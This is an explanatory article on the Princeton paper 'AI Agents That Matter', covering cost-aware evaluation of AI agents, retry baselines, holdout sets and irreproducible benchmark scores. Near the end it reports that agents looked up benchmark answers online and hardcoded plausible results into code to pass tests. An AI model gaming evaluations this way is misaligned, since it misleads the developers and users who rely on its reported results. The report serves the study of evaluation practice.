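# "AI Agents That Matter": cost-aware evaluation and overstated agent capability

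## How AI agents were tested in early 2024

*AI Agents That Matter* is a 2024 research paper on how AI agents are tested, by Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl, Zachary Siegel, Nitya Nadgir and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University. An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code terminal, to complete a task. The paper argues that agents differ enough from the models inside them that researchers need to rethink how they test agents. The usual tests recorded how often an agent succeeded but ignored what it cost. Many also allowed shortcuts, and the published scores were often hard to reproduce. The paper argues that these problems encouraged developers to build agents that did well on tests without being useful, and made people too optimistic about what agents could do.

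The argument about cost first appeared in *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, a blog post by Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan published on 30 April 2024. The full paper, *AI Agents That Matter*, followed as a five-author preprint on 1 July 2024, and a revised version appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2025. The experiments date from the spring of 2024 and mostly used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores reflect that year's agents and are weak evidence about current ones.

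### Agents and single model calls

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the companies that run models usually charge per token. In April 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for the version of GPT-4 in the paper's main experiment, and a twentieth as much for GPT-3.5. The money spent on running a model, as opposed to training it, is called inference cost. Someone who types in a question and takes the first answer pays for one call to the model.

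An agent makes many calls to a language model. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, controls when to call the model, which tools to offer it and what to do with its output. "AI Agents That Matter" calls this software the "agent architecture". In a programming agent, the scaffold might send the model a task, run the code it returns, include any error message in the next call, and repeat this until the code works or the run reaches its spending limit. These runs can be expensive. The developers of SWE-Agent, an agent that fixes problems in software, capped each run at $4, which the paper estimates is enough for hundreds of thousands of tokens.

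The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of calls. *New paper*, the blog post that accompanied the preprint, describes a flight-booking agent that needs dozens of calls, each with an independent 2% chance of going wrong. With 50 calls, the chance that all go right is about 36% (0.98^50). The group thought this partly explained why the first ambitious agent products, such as the Rabbit R1 and the Humane AI Pin, had flopped. The makers of both gadgets promised to reduce people's dependence on their phones, but the gadgets were slow and unreliable.

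There is no agreed line between an agent and other software. An older textbook definition covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would make a thermostat an agent. Kapoor and colleagues did not add a definition of their own. They treat agency as a matter of degree, and they went through existing definitions to find the properties that lead researchers to describe a system as more "agentic". These fall into three clusters:

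- Environment and goals. A system is more agentic if it works in a complex environment, for instance one with many kinds of task, several parties with a stake in the outcome, a long stretch of time in which to act, or unexpected changes. It is also more agentic if it pursues complex goals without instructions on how to reach them.
- User interface and supervision. A system is more agentic if people can instruct it in ordinary language and it then acts for them with little oversight. A plain chatbot cannot act in the world, but a chatbot with a plugin that connects it to the user's email can do so to some extent.
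- System design. A system is more agentic if it uses tools, or if it plans, for example by splitting a goal into subgoals or reviewing its earlier output. It also matters whether the model's output determines what happens next or a fixed program calls the model at set points.

The coding agents in the paper's main experiment solve short programming problems one at a time. This environment is very simple, so they count as agents mostly because of their design.

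### Benchmarks, leaderboards and HumanEval

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The usual score is accuracy, the share of tasks a system completes correctly. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their benchmark scores, and in early 2024 the website Papers With Code kept a widely used one. By then, researchers had released more than a dozen benchmarks for agents, covering areas such as web browsing, programming and tool use. They also tested agents on older benchmarks built for models, of which HumanEval is the most important for the paper.

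OpenAI researchers introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) to test Codex, an early code-writing model. It has 164 short Python problems, some about as hard as a simple software interview question. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing problems. Each problem gives the model the opening of a function and a short description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. Software then runs the finished function against tests, 7.7 per problem on average.

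One problem is to add up the odd numbers in even positions in a list (programmers count positions from zero). The description includes three worked examples. In the first, the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12. The largest Codex model solved this problem on 17% of its tries. It succeeded 90% of the time on an easier problem, adding one to every number in a list, and 0.5% of the time on a harder one, undoing a function that shuffles the letters of a text in groups of three.

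A typical HumanEval problem comes with two sets of tests. The description contains worked examples, which the model and the scaffold can use, and a separate set of tests determines whether the answer is scored as correct. In the original benchmark, three of the 164 descriptions have no examples. This hardly matters for a single model call, but an agent that checks its work against the examples cannot do so on those three problems. Kapoor and colleagues therefore used a modified version in which the developers of one of the agents had added the missing examples.

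HumanEval's scoring tests are separate but public. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), which documents the properties of AI benchmarks, lists the public tests as a weakness because a model may have seen them in training. It also lists the small number of problems and the restriction to Python as weaknesses.

### Why repeated calls raise accuracy

Language models choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but the models of 2024 gave varying answers even at temperature zero. The same prompt can therefore produce a wrong program on one call and a right one on the next. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the problem that Codex solved 17% of the time, ten tries give about an 84% chance of at least one correct program. For the one it solved 0.5%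 of the time, a hundred tries give about a 39% chance.

Chen and colleagues saw this effect across the whole benchmark. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try each and 70.2% with a hundred. But the second figure counts a problem as solved if any of the hundred programs passes the scoring tests. As the team points out, this amounts to having an oracle pick the best program, which someone who needs a working function doesn't have. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% with one try and 77.5% with a hundred tries and the oracle. When the team instead picked the program to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved only 44.5%, because the model often produced a correct program that this method didn't pick.

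This is where the worked examples come in. A very simple agent can use them as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the problem description to the model and receives a program.
2. It runs the program on the worked examples in the description.
3. If the program fails any of them, the scaffold calls the model again, up to some maximum number of tries.
4. Once a program passes all of them, the scaffold stops and submits it.
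5. The benchmark's software runs the scoring tests on that one submission.

Suppose the model's first program for the odd-numbers problem doesn't check whether the numbers are odd. It passes the first two examples, whose lists have only odd numbers in the even positions, but fails the third, which triggers another call. The loop involves no planning or analysis of the error. The method isn't cheating, because it never uses the scoring tests. Kapoor and colleagues let their own retry agents use only the examples in the description. The method can still accept an incorrect program. For instance, a program that mishandles negative numbers would pass all three examples, because none of them contains a negative number.

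A scaffold can get better answers by calling the model many times and taking the most common answer, even when it has no way to check them. Other researchers had found worthwhile gains from this on school mathematics, chess and general-knowledge questions. The gains from repeated calls can be much larger where answers are easy to check, as with code or formal proofs.

One of the paper's examples is AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's system for programming contests. Kapoor and colleagues summarize its accuracy as rising from close to 0% with a single try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. The results come from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022). AlphaCode generates a huge number of programs and discards the ones that fail the examples in the problem statement, about 99% of them. The full version then groups the rest by how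 they behave and submits at most ten. A problem counts as solved if any of the ten passes the hidden tests, which is a more generous rule than the single submission in the loop above.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that there is "seemingly no limit" to the amount of computing that can raise accuracy in this way. The detailed figures support this, although the gains shrink as the number of samples grows. On problems set aside from training, and without the grouping step, the larger AlphaCode model solved 16.9% with a thousand samples, 23.9% with ten thousand, 28.2% with a hundred thousand and 31.8% with a million. The successive tenfold increases therefore added 7.0, 4.3 and 3.6 points, and Li and colleagues warn that the costs "quickly become prohibitive". They also found that better models gain more from each extra batch of samples, so improving the model can greatly reduce the number of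 samples needed.

A leaderboard that shows only accuracy doesn't show how much developers spent to reach their scores. A developer with enough money can keep raising an agent's score by paying for more tries, so a higher score may reflect a better design or just more spending. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues want cost reported even by researchers who only want to know which agent designs are good.

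### What researchers thought was behind the top scores

In the spring of 2024, many researchers attributed agents' high scores to better ideas. "AI Agents That Matter" examines three prominent HumanEval agents with public code. When a program fails its tests, Reflexion has the model write a comment on what went wrong and then try again. LDB (LLM debugger) uses a model to find and repair the bug. LATS, introduced in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), explores several alternative approaches.

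All three agents also get more than one try. If one of them beats a single call to GPT-4, the gain may come from the reflection, debugging or search, or from the extra tries. The obvious test is to compare the agent with a plain retry loop on the same model. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had proposed a new agent and made this comparison on HumanEval. One earlier study had measured the effect of retries on the benchmark, but it didn't include GPT-4 and wasn't meant to support any particular complex design.

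On 20 March 2024, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng predicted in The Batch (2024), the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, that agent workflows would drive "massive AI progress" that year, perhaps more than the next generation of models would. Ng's main evidence was a set of scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% in a single try and GPT-4 scored 67.0%, but GPT-3.5 in an agent loop scored up to 95.1%. Ng recommended four design patterns: reflection, tool use, planning, and collaboration between several agents.

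The comparison was wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues showed in their April post. The 95.1% seems to have been LDB's reported score, and in that setup GPT-3.5 only looked for bugs in code that GPT-4 had written. The error began in the LDB paper and spread to the Papers With Code leaderboard. The single-try scores were also out of date. They appeared to come from OpenAI's technical report of March 2023, and when the Princeton group ran the April 2024 versions of the models, they got 73.9% for GPT-3.5 and 89.6% for GPT-4. Because GPT-4 scored nearly 90% on its own, much less improvement could be attributed to a scaffold.

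The group's retry loops did about as well on HumanEval as the elaborate agents for less money, but HumanEval problems are easy. "AI Agents That Matter" leaves open whether planning and reflection might help on harder programming tasks. In the 2025 journal version, Kapoor and colleagues softened the passage further and added a counterexample in which o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, outperformed the older GPT-4o with retries and reflection, even after accounting for the computing used.

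### The five recommendations

The paper's proposals go beyond cost, and *New paper* sums them up as five recommendations:

1. Control for cost in every comparison of agents, since repeated calls alone can raise accuracy.
2. Optimise accuracy and cost together when designing an agent, because a cheaper design may be just as accurate.
3. Distinguish tests that answer scientific questions about models from tests that help a developer choose a system for a product, and use actual dollar costs for the product tests.
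4. Prevent shortcuts by keeping suitable test material away from agent developers, with more unfamiliar material for agents that claim to be more general.
5. Standardise the way researchers run agent benchmarks, so that others can reproduce the scores.

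## What the paper found when it counted cost

### The HumanEval experiment

In April 2024, Kapoor and colleagues ran LDB, LATS and Reflexion on HumanEval's 164 problems and recorded what each agent spent on model calls as well as how many problems it solved. They also ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a single call per problem, and three simple loops of their own:

- Retry calls GPT-4 at temperature zero until a program passes the worked examples, up to five tries in all.
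- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, from 0 on the first try to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two. Later programs are then more likely to differ from the ones that failed.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model, Meta's Llama-3 8B. After each failure it moves to the next model in a list: GPT-3.5, then Llama-3 70B, then GPT-4.

The elaborate agents do more work on each problem. LDB runs up to ten rounds of debugging, and LATS runs up to eight rounds of search. LATS and Reflexion also have the model write its own tests.

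The group ran every agent five times. The table gives each agent's mean, lowest and highest accuracy, and the mean cost of one run through all 164 problems.

| Agent | Accuracy (range) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% (72.0–76.2) | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 91.0% (89.0–92.1) | $2.19 |
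| Warming | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 for both jobs | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |

Warming and the best version of LDB differed by 0.1 points, less than a fifth of one problem, but LDB cost 2.6 times as much. The Princeton group created that version by using GPT-4 as the debugger, a setup LDB's developers had not tested. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and scored slightly below a single call to GPT-4. Among the cheaper methods, escalation scored higher than LDB running on GPT-3.5 alone (80.2% for $0.63) and cost less than half as much.

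Reflexion, and LDB with GPT-4 in both roles, cost over 50% more than warming. Kapoor and colleagues' summary gives that figure for Reflexion and LDB generally, but LDB with GPT-3.5 as the debugger cost slightly less than warming and was about two points less accurate.

The newest models might have seen HumanEval's problems in training, so the group repeated the experiment with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Warming scored 90.6%, and LDB with GPT-4 in both roles scored 91.2% at 2.4 times warming's cost. LATS scored 83.5% and cost $360. The pattern held, but the older models could also have seen the problems, because HumanEval had been public since 2021.

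### The Pareto frontier

"AI Agents That Matter" plots agents' accuracy against their cost and draws the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent, or mixture of agents, beats on both measures. Mixtures count because anyone can make one by using agent A with some probability on each problem and agent B otherwise. The mixture's average cost and accuracy then lie on the straight line between A and B.

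This is why a single GPT-4 call is off the frontier, even though no single agent in the table is both cheaper and more accurate. GPT-4 costs $1.93 and gets 89.6%. Escalation costs $0.27 and gets 85.0%, and warming costs $2.45 and gets 93.2%. Choosing warming with probability (1.93 − 0.27) / (2.45 − 0.27), or about 76%, and escalation otherwise also costs $1.93 on average, but the expected accuracy is 85.0 + 0.76 × (93.2 − 85.0), or about 91.2%. The cheaper version of LDB is off the frontier for the same reason. It gets 91.0% for $2.19, while a mixture with the same average cost gets about 92.2%.

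On the raw averages, LDB with GPT-4 in both roles is still on the frontier, because nothing else reached its 93.3% accuracy. But Kapoor and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between it and warming. Moving from escalation to warming costs about 16 cents for each extra problem solved, compared with about $24 for moving from warming to LDB, if LDB's extra accuracy is real.

### When retrying works

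The experiment is good evidence that a few retries do as well as the elaborate scaffolds on HumanEval with GPT-4. It is weaker evidence about other tasks, because the retry loops need worked examples to check each program against. How much retrying can help depends on how good that check is.

Suppose each try is right with probability p, right answers always pass the check, and a wrong answer passes with probability f. A try can pass by being right, which has probability p, or by being wrong and slipping through, which has probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

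p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The formula doesn't include the number of tries, because more tries make the loop more likely to accept something but don't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. If p and f are both 0.1, a loop with an unlimited budget would get the problem right only about 53% of the time, and a model that is right 60% of the time would beat it with one call. If the check is perfect, as with software that verifies formal proofs, f is zero and enough retries will solve any problem that the model has some chance of solving.

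In the HumanEval experiment, escalation scored 85.0%, compared with 89.6% for GPT-4 alone, even though it can call GPT-4 whenever the cheaper models fail. Kapoor and colleagues explain that some programs from the cheaper models pass the worked examples but fail the scoring tests. Escalation accepts these programs without calling GPT-4.

Three of the five authors studied the problem directly a few months later in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). They accepted programs that passed HumanEval's scoring tests, then used HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests, to find out which of those programs were correct. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. Some models couldn't match a single try by GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, even with unlimited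 tries.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, they split the problems into an easy group (58% of them), which the model gets right 87% of the time, and a hard group, which it gets right 13% of the time. Its overall accuracy with one try is therefore about 56%. A wrong program has a 25% chance of passing the check. Applying the formula to each group gives a ceiling of 96% on the easy problems and 37% on the hard ones, or about 72% overall. With a perfect check, the ceiling would be 100%.

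Retrying looks even worse if an undetected bug does harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that the loop accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they counted computing as free. Easy problems are solved within a few tries, so later tries go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

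They wrote that these results weaken the support for claims that retrying is an effective way to raise accuracy, and included their own earlier paper among those making such claims. The journal version of "AI Agents That Matter", published six months later, still said there is "seemingly no limit" to the amount of computing that can raise accuracy, a claim that is safe only where the check is close to perfect.

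In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) later measured f for 17 models on HumanEval. Only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the scoring tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weak models' accepted programs are less trustworthy, because a strong model makes few mistakes, even though the ones it makes are harder to catch. For illustration, a model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.31 has a ceiling of 97%, while one with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015 has a ceiling of 88%.

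Real checks also reject right answers. Iyengar looked at an agent that fixes reported problems in real software, with a language model judging each fix. When the agent had only one attempt, submitting every fix solved 32.5% of the problems. Submitting only the fixes the judge rated above 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good fixes and the agent couldn't try again. Most work that people want agents to do comes without worked examples, so it is closer to this case than to HumanEval.

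### The revised claim about reasoning

The July 2024 preprint also found a lack of evidence that planning, reflection and debugging were responsible for the gains in agents' scores. It called these "System 2" approaches, after the psychological term for slow, deliberate thinking. In the May 2025 journal version, Kapoor and colleagues changed the heading of this passage to a "lack of clarity" about where the gains came from. They also removed a sentence that blamed the popularity of these ideas on researchers' failure to test simple baselines.

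Their o1 counterexample comes from a September 2024 test in which the research group Epoch AI checked whether an early version of o1 was better than GPT-4o only because it used more computing per question. Giving GPT-4o more computing didn't close the gap. So deliberate reasoning can improve results more than using the same amount of computing for retries.

The o1 result isn't evidence for the 2024 scaffolds, because o1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning, whereas LDB, LATS and Reflexion put software around a model without that training. The advantage of trained reasoning also depends on the task. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared reasoning models with repeated runs of conventional models, using a perfect check to pick out any correct answer. The conventional models came close to the average performance of the best reasoning models on some tasks, but a large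 gap remained on others, even with very many runs.

### Designing for accuracy and cost together

Developers who measure an agent's cost can also try to reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from more than one Wikipedia article. They used DSPy, a software framework that improves an agent's prompts automatically. One of its methods runs the agent on practice questions and adds the cases where it succeeds to the prompt as examples. These examples raise accuracy but add tokens to every later call, and DSPy's standard settings allow up to eight of them without regard to cost.

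The group changed the search to look for both high accuracy and short prompts. The search could vary the number and choice of examples, the temperature at each step, and whether to include formatting instructions. The group used 100 questions for the search and another 200 for the test. An agent succeeded on a question if it found all the Wikipedia articles needed to answer it, so accuracy here refers to finding sources, not to the final answer.

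With GPT-3.5, the new design found the right articles for 50.9% of the questions, compared with 47.0% and 49.5% for DSPy's two standard methods, and its running cost was 53% lower. With Llama-3 70B, it found them for 60.1% of the questions, slightly below the standard methods' 62.2% and 61.7%, and its running cost was 41% lower. A gap of two points on 200 questions is only four questions.

The search costs money, so the saving depends on how often people use the agent. With GPT-3.5, the search cost $2.71, compared with $0.03 for DSPy's simpler method. After that, 100 questions cost $0.174 instead of $0.384, a saving of 0.21 cents per question. The extra $2.68 therefore pays for itself after about 1,280 questions, and at a million questions the new design would save about $2,100. With Llama-3 70B, the break-even point is about 1,330 questions. DSPy's other standard method also runs a costly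 search, so the new design is cheaper than that one almost from the start.

The journal version added GPT-4 to the comparison. The redesigned agent on Llama-3 70B was about as accurate as an agent on GPT-4, for less than half the cost. But no design brought GPT-3.5 up to the level of Llama-3 70B, so a cheaper model with a better scaffold can't always replace a better model.

### Two kinds of evaluation

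Whether a benchmark should measure cost in dollars depends on who will use the result. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish model evaluation, in which researchers study what makes one model better than another, from downstream evaluation, in which a developer chooses a system for a product. Dollar prices cause problems for researchers because they fall over time, so old results can't be compared with new ones, and because a large company may be able to charge less for reasons unrelated to its model's design. Researchers do better to control for something like the computing used in training. A developer needs to know the price, so downstream evaluation should include it.

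"AI Agents That Matter" uses NovelQA, a benchmark of about 2,300 questions on 88 novels, as its example of a test that suits one purpose and misleads for the other. One common way to answer such questions, the long-context method, is to put the entire novel into the prompt. Another, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is to search the novel for relevant passages and give the model only those. The researchers' version of RAG used ten passages of 1,000 characters each. They ran both methods once with GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions, and accuracy was nearly the same, at 67.8% for long context and 67.9% for RAG.

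NovelQA cost $99.80 to run with long context and $52.80 with RAG, which makes RAG look about half as expensive. But the benchmark asks all the questions about a novel at once, so the long-context method pays to process each book only once. A reader using a chatbot would probably ask one question at a time. "AI Agents That Matter" calculates that a single question about a new novel would cost $1.12 with long context and 5 cents with RAG, or about 22 times as much with long context. Asking all the benchmark's questions separately with long context would have cost around $2,590. Batching is fine for testing whether a model can understand a long text, but it would badly mislead a developer who used the results to plan a product.

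Substitutes for price can mislead in the same way. When the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B in 2024, it published a chart comparing models by active parameters, the internal numbers a model uses to process each token. The chart made an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, appear to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 the computing provider Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B. Kapoor and colleagues suspected that Mistral chose this measure because it made its own models look good, and warned that comparisons would become useless if every company did the same.

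One objection to measuring cost in dollars is that the figures go out of date. Providers charge different amounts for the same model, offer discounts for bulk use and can change their prices suddenly. In April 2024, OpenAI charged three times as much per input token for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as for the newest one. Prices can also change which system is best. On a set of programming-contest problems, Iyengar found that always using the strongest model was the best policy if all models cost the same per token, but lost about 0.9 points if larger models cost proportionally more.

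The group addresses changing prices by publishing input and output token counts along with dollar costs, and they built a simple web page that recalculates the costs at current prices. They also point out that nearly all the money in their main HumanEval comparison went on calls to GPT-4, so a change in its price would leave the ratios between those agents' costs much the same. This is less true of escalation, whose advantage depends on the price gap between small and large models.

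### Cost reporting since 2024

Reasoning models gave people another reason to look at cost. After testing the first o1 models, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, wrote in *OpenAI o1 results* that comparing systems' outputs was no longer enough, because a system can use more or less computation on the same question. It predicted many more charts of accuracy against computation.

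In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked eight papers that introduce agent benchmarks and found that none reported inference cost (*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, 2026). They would have accepted token counts, a dollar figure or the running time. AgentBench came closest, giving an approximate number of model calls. One person did the scoring, and for two of the papers had only the abstract and the instructions in the code repository.

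The audit isn't a fair test of whether "AI Agents That Matter" changed anyone's practice, since the 2024 preprint already cites at least five of the eight papers. But *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, still describes cost as a gap in reporting. It adds that without a stated and matched budget, readers can't tell whether a better method or more spending produced an improvement.

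Some independent testers publish costs. Artificial Analysis, for example, lists running costs beside models' scores on its Intelligence Index. A developer with a lot of easy work can use both figures to decide whether a cheaper, lower-scoring model is good enough.

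## Shortcuts, missing holdouts and scores that could not be reproduced

### Overfitting and holdout sets

A score can mislead even when it is reported with its cost, because an agent may overfit, doing well on a benchmark's tasks by methods that fail on new ones. Overfitting is easy on agent benchmarks because they are small, typically with a few hundred tasks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a lookup table storing the answer to every task could in principle score 100% on many of these benchmarks. A lookup table is easy to spot in the code, but other forms of overfitting are much harder to see.

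"AI Agents That Matter" considers this a more serious problem than contamination, in which test questions appear in a model's training data. This is because a developer can write knowledge of the test directly into the scaffold, while a model may not remember a question it has seen.

The usual protection is a holdout set, which is test material that developers can't see while they build the system. For a program with one job, such as a spam filter, a fresh batch of emails is enough. But people expect a general agent to handle jobs that its developers never listed, and fresh examples of familiar jobs can't test that. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose that the more general the agent's purpose, the more the holdout must differ from the material that developers can see. They apply this rule at four levels of generality and survey existing benchmarks to see how many have a suitable holdout.

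| Level of generality | What to hold out | Suitable, 2024 preprint | Suitable, 2025 journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific: one task in stable conditions | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific: one task in changing conditions | Examples of a different kind | 3 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general: any task in one field, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 | 3 of 18 |
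| Fully general: tasks in many fields | Whole fields | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| All benchmarks | | 5 of 17 | 8 of 33 |

Seven of the 17 benchmarks in the preprint had no holdout and no stated plan to add one. In the journal version, Kapoor and colleagues put that number at 17 of 33. They leniently accepted a stated intention to create a suitable holdout. Many developers hadn't said how general their benchmark was supposed to be, so the group had to guess its level of generality, and the result depends on that guess. SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in real software, held out software projects that were new but similar to the visible ones. That would be enough at the first level, but the group placed SWE-bench at the second, where it fails. Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, passed at the third level because its developers held out two whole categories of website.

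Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark developers responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing one benchmark that doesn't allow them is much easier than inspecting every agent tested on it. They also advise developers to consider keeping the holdout secret.

### STeP and WebArena

WebArena shows what can happen without a holdout. It has 812 tasks on working copies of six websites, including Reddit, Wikipedia and the code-hosting site GitLab. One task is to find the addresses of all US international airports within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. In 2024 the agent STeP led the leaderboard with 35.8%, more than double the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over ten points ahead of the next agent.

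STeP's developers hardcoded procedures for the benchmark's specific tasks. Several of the Reddit tasks involve opening a user's profile, which STeP does by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's base address. This fails if the site changes its address format. WebArena's copies of websites don't change, so the score doesn't reflect this weakness. A task may also need dozens of such procedures, so even a small chance of failure in each one adds up.

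Kapoor and colleagues expect that STeP's accuracy would be "drastically lower" on unfamiliar websites, where none of the hardcoded procedures would apply. They didn't test this, so the size of the drop is unknown. They also acknowledge that STeP's developers had a different aim from WebArena's. The developers wanted to build procedures that an agent could combine to carry out fixed tasks known in advance, and hardcoding makes sense for that purpose. The 35.8% score is misleading only if someone, such as a company choosing an agent for a product, takes it as a measure of how well the agent would handle the web in general.

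Benchmarks can also make agents look less useful than they are, because most allow no human help. In real use, a person can correct an agent or confirm an important step. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study by Shi and colleagues in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

### Reported and reproduced scores

The Princeton group also ran each agent's published code five times on HumanEval and compared the results with the scores the agents' developers had reported.

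| System | Reported | Rerun mean | Rerun range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDB, debugging Reflexion's programs with GPT-3.5 | 95.1% | 88.9% | 86.6–91.5% |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 94.4% | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 89.6% | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% |
| LATS, GPT-3.5 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 78.7–83.5% |
| LDB, GPT-3.5 for both jobs | 82.9% | 80.2% | 78.7–82.9% |
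| GPT-4, one call, in the LDB paper | 75.0% | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% |

The LDB paper reported 95.1% for its best agent and 75.0% for plain GPT-4, a lead of 20.1 points. In the reruns, the agent scored 88.9% and GPT-4 scored 89.6%, putting GPT-4 0.7 points ahead. Most of the change came from GPT-4's score, which rose by nearly 15 points, while the agent's fell by about six. The two also scored nearly the same when the group repeated the test with the June 2023 models (86.7% for the agent and 86.5% for GPT-4), so the newer version of GPT-4 in the reruns doesn't explain the result.

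Five of the six agent scores fell in the reruns and one rose. Some of the differences have known causes. LATS's developers checked some programs against only part of HumanEval's scoring tests, which let wrong programs pass and added about three points. Reflexion's developers left out the three problems without worked examples and didn't report it. Even if Reflexion had failed all three, its score would have dropped only from 91.0% to about 89.3%. LATS's developers dropped the same three problems and one more, while LDB's developers wrote the missing examples themselves. The Papers With Code leaderboard ranked these scores together even though they came from different versions of the benchmark.

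WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, so an agent that attempts the posting tasks one after another will start to fail. The limit affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in STeP's evaluation. In one of them, STeP had to ask on a Pittsburgh forum where new drivers could practise. The site refused the post and the agent correctly gave up, but the log records the task as a success. STeP therefore lost some points to the posting limit and gained others from the scoring error. Its developers also left eight tasks out of the evaluation for unclear reasons.

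Repeated runs would expose some of these problems but are expensive. SWE-bench has over 2,000 tasks, so one complete run of SWE-Agent at its limit of $4 per task could cost more than $8,000. This may be why developers rarely published error bars.

Kapoor and colleagues blame poor standardization more than individual error. Without a common way to run a benchmark, each team writes or adapts its own scoring software, which introduces differences and bugs. Still, some of the errors were ordinary mistakes. The LDB paper, for example, misstated which model had written the code. The criticized teams had shared their code, which made the checks possible, and the developers of LDB and LATS acknowledged errors and planned to correct their papers.

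### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The 2024 preprint called for a standard framework for testing agents, and the Princeton group then built one with researchers elsewhere. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the software, which runs agents on nine benchmarks, records every model call and tracks the cost. It spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours. The researchers used it to run 21,730 trials with nine models, for about $40,000 in total. Each trial was one attempt by an agent at one task. The tasks covered web browsing, programming, scientific research and airline customer service.

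Higher spending often brought little gain in accuracy. The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost for only one of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, while one using GPT-5 with a different scaffold cost $171 and scored about two points higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model, was on the frontier for seven benchmarks, though a weak model can be on the frontier if it is cheap enough.

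The team also compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. For Anthropic's models, however, "high" meant a reasoning budget of only 4,096 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of much longer reasoning.

Because the software keeps full logs, the team could check how agents had reached their answers. They used a language model to search the logs for suspicious behaviour and checked a sample of its findings by hand. On AssistantBench, which tests agents on questions that require web research, they found eight cases of an agent finding the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. On two scientific programming benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The agents took these shortcuts themselves during the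 test, without their developers having to build them in.

The team discovered from the logs that there was a leak in a scaffold they had used for TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The scaffold, which came from the benchmark's official code repository, gives the model a few worked examples, and some of these were actual test tasks. The team had already paid for the runs by then, and excluded the scaffold from their analysis.

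Other faults made agents look worse. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had hit an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. A larger correction came later on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. The best agent with the team's own scaffold scored 51.1%. In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the Princeton group about an updated scaffold that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8%, or 95.5% after people corrected the grading by hand, according to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website. The group declared the benchmark solved.

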